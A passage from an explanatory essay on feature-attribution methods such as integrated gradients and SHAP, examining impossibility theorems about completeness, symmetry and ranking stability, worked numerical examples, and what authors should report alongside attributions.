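| 1 − x/3 up to 3/4, then x | 0 | 1 |

The outputs of the first two models both rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the current input, so a complete method must give x a share of 1 in each. But raising x from its current value raises the first output and lowers the second. Suppose a decision rule answers "falls" with probability h when the share is 1. It is right about the second model with probability h and about the first with probability 1 − h. These two probabilities sum to 1, and taking the worst case over more models can only lower the sum.

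The third model has a share of zero even though, near the input, its output changes as fast as x does. It behaves exactly like the first model there and differs only in its slope to the left of 3/4. Adjusting that slope can give the model any share without changing the behaviour the user is asking about. Each of these models needs at most one ReLU.

The gradient at the input distinguishes the first two models. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the gradient is perfectly reliable in a small enough neighbourhood. This is true of each model separately, but no single neighbourhood works for every model in a rich class, because an output can be flat at the input and rise steeply just beyond it. Their proposition therefore needs a limit on how quickly the slope can change.

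IG satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem limits what a user can infer from the result. It doesn't show that any axioms conflict, although Sarpong and Commey summarise it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

### How far the theorem reaches

Bilodeau and colleagues point out that stronger assumptions about the model can avoid the impossibility. For a linear model, a feature's share divided by its displacement is its coefficient. Under the weaker assumption that the output either never falls or never rises as a feature increases, the sign of a nonzero IG share divided by the feature's displacement shows which is true.

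The theorem is also about the worst case, and training may rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add an average-case result for models of the form a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the input is 1, and the average of Xⁿ over the baselines X lies between 1/2 and 1. They state that the share and the slope at the input have different signs in 25% to 50% of cases.

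The proof leaves out the average of X itself, so it works only if that average is zero. With n = 2 and baselines of 0.8 and −0.8, each equally likely, the signs disagree about 31% of the time. A single baseline of 0.8 also meets the stated conditions, but the signs then disagree only about 2% of the time.

#### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset and explained 20 test examples with each. To find the true behaviour, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. One task was to tell whether raising a feature would raise the output, which someone advising a loan applicant would need to know. The other was to identify features that the output was unusually sensitive to, which could help detect a model that relies on a watermark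 in an X-ray.

They plotted correct detections against false alarms for 40 decision thresholds, without summary statistics. SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model to outputs near the input) sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

The first task puts SHAP and IG at a disadvantage on tabular data. The test treats a high share as evidence that raising the feature raises the output, but a share also depends on the direction of the displacement. For the linear model 2x with baseline 0 and input −1, the share is −2, although raising x raises the output. One of the two IG baselines was the mean of the data, and many feature values lie below the mean. The other was each feature's minimum, which avoids this problem, and IG generally did better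 with it. Dividing the shares by the displacements would have made the test fairer, but the theorem would still apply, because it allows any decision rule.

#### Querying the model directly

The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to change the feature and run the model. To check whether a feature matters, a program draws n random values within the range of interest and reports an effect if the output rises for any of them. It never reports an effect that isn't there. If the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature, and the effect to be detected has size ε somewhere in a range of length δ, they give the probability of detecting it as

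1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five evaluations detect the effect with probability above 90%. For ten features that change together, the formula raises the fraction to the tenth power and requires about 22,000 evaluations.

The formula applies only when the output's peak is not near the edge of the range. If the peak is at the edge, only half as many values of each feature reveal it. One feature then needs 11 evaluations, and ten features need about 22 million. With evenly spaced values, three evaluations are always enough for a single feature in this example. Answering a question about one feature therefore takes few direct queries, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

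### Interchangeable features with different values

Two features are interchangeable if swapping them never changes F. The usual symmetry axiom requires interchangeable features to receive equal shares only if they have equal values. A stronger version, which Taimeskhanov and Garreau call strong symmetry, requires equal shares whatever the values. They show that it contradicts completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom.

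The argument uses indicator functions, which are 1 when a condition holds and 0 otherwise. Let F be the number of non-negative values among x₁ and x₂, and let both be negative in the baseline.

1. F is the sum of two indicator functions, one for each feature.
2. By completeness and the dummy axiom, the whole change in each indicator goes to its own feature.
3. At the input (1, −1), only the first indicator has changed, so by linearity the shares for F are 1 and 0.
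4. Swapping the features never changes F, so strong symmetry requires 1/2 for each.

The conflict arises even without jumps. For x₁ + x₂ between (0, 0) and (2, 1), the three axioms assign 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, while strong symmetry requires 3/2 for each.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau see the contradiction as a sign that the usual axioms are too rigid, but it could equally be a reason to reject strong symmetry. The two features play the same role in x₁ + x₂, but x₁ moved twice as far, so an explanation of why the output rose by 3 should treat them differently.

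### Rankings that change when a model is retrained

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) use "complete" in a different sense. They study rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average absolute SHAP value over a dataset. A ranking is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair. It is faithful to a model if it agrees with the order of that model's importance scores, and stable if it stays the same when the model is retrained.

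Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can have all three properties if retraining can reverse the order of two features. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for every trained model. The ranking therefore contradicts any model in which the other feature scores higher. They describe the proof as deliberately simple, and most of their preprint concerns when such reversals occur.

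Correlated features are the main reason that models with nearly the same predictions can have different complete attributions. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal throughout the data. The models 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂ then make nearly the same predictions, and training could produce either. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the integrated gradients attributions are (2, 1) for the first model and (1, 2) for the second. Both sum to 3, as completeness requires, but they rank the features in opposite orders.

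Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings on 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose training several models and averaging the absolute importance scores, which gives interchangeable features roughly equal scores. In simulated data with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9, they found that single models reversed the order of correlated features in 16% to 19% of comparisons, well below the 50% they derive for exactly interchangeable features. Averaging 25 models reduced the rate to between 3% and 4%.

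The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce. In the example, it gives each feature 3/2, but if the deployed model is 2x₁ + x₂, x₁ has twice the effect of x₂. Averages of absolute scores also lose completeness in the usual sense, because shares of opposite sign no longer cancel.

This theorem doesn't prevent shares from satisfying completeness. Caraker and colleagues are therefore imprecise when they say Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

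### What completeness is useful for

Completeness gives the shares a definite unit and scale. A gradient measures output per unit of a feature, so the numbers for age and income aren't directly comparable. Gradient times input puts every score in units of output, but the scores needn't sum to the change in output. With a complete method, a user can add the shares of the pixels in a region to find what fraction of the change the method assigns to it. If the shares of all the features don't sum to the change, the code may also contain an error.

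Complete attributions measure something different from what Bilodeau and colleagues test. In the first two models of the table, a share of 1 correctly measures how much of the rise between 0 and 1 belongs to x. A bank may need this kind of measurement to explain why an applicant scored higher than a reference applicant, but an applicant who wants to know what to change needs to know how the model behaves near the current input.

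When two inputs x and y have the same baseline, their total attributions differ by F(x) − F(y), so totals can be compared across inputs. Comparing the shares of individual features this way can be misleading. For x₁²·x₂ with baseline (0, 0), IG gives (2/3, 1/3) at the input (1, 1) and (0, 0) at the input (1, 0). Subtracting the second from the first assigns two thirds of the difference to x₁, although x₁ is the same in both inputs. IG from (1, 0) to (1, 1) assigns the whole difference to x₂.

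### What authors should report

Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, so a published heatmap or ranking should come with the assumptions behind it. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Their survey proposes a ten-item reporting checklist and traces many disagreements to five choices:

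| Choice | Question it answers | Methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | SHAP |
| Reference | What is the input compared with? | IG, DeepLIFT |
| Path | Which route leads from the reference to the input? | IG, Guided IG, Blur-IG |
| Perturbation distribution | Which nearby inputs count as local? | LIME, occlusion |
| Conservation rule | What quantity does the method pass back through the network? | LRP, DeepLIFT |

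A complete attribution does not by itself establish a causal effect. A causal effect is the change that would result from intervening on a feature, and an attribution measures that change only under further assumptions about how the data arose.

In the running example, x₁²·x₂ at the input (1, 1), IG with baseline (1, 0) gives shares of 0 and 1, and so does the path that starts at (0, 0) and moves x₁ first. A reader can tell these apart only if the author states the baseline and the path.
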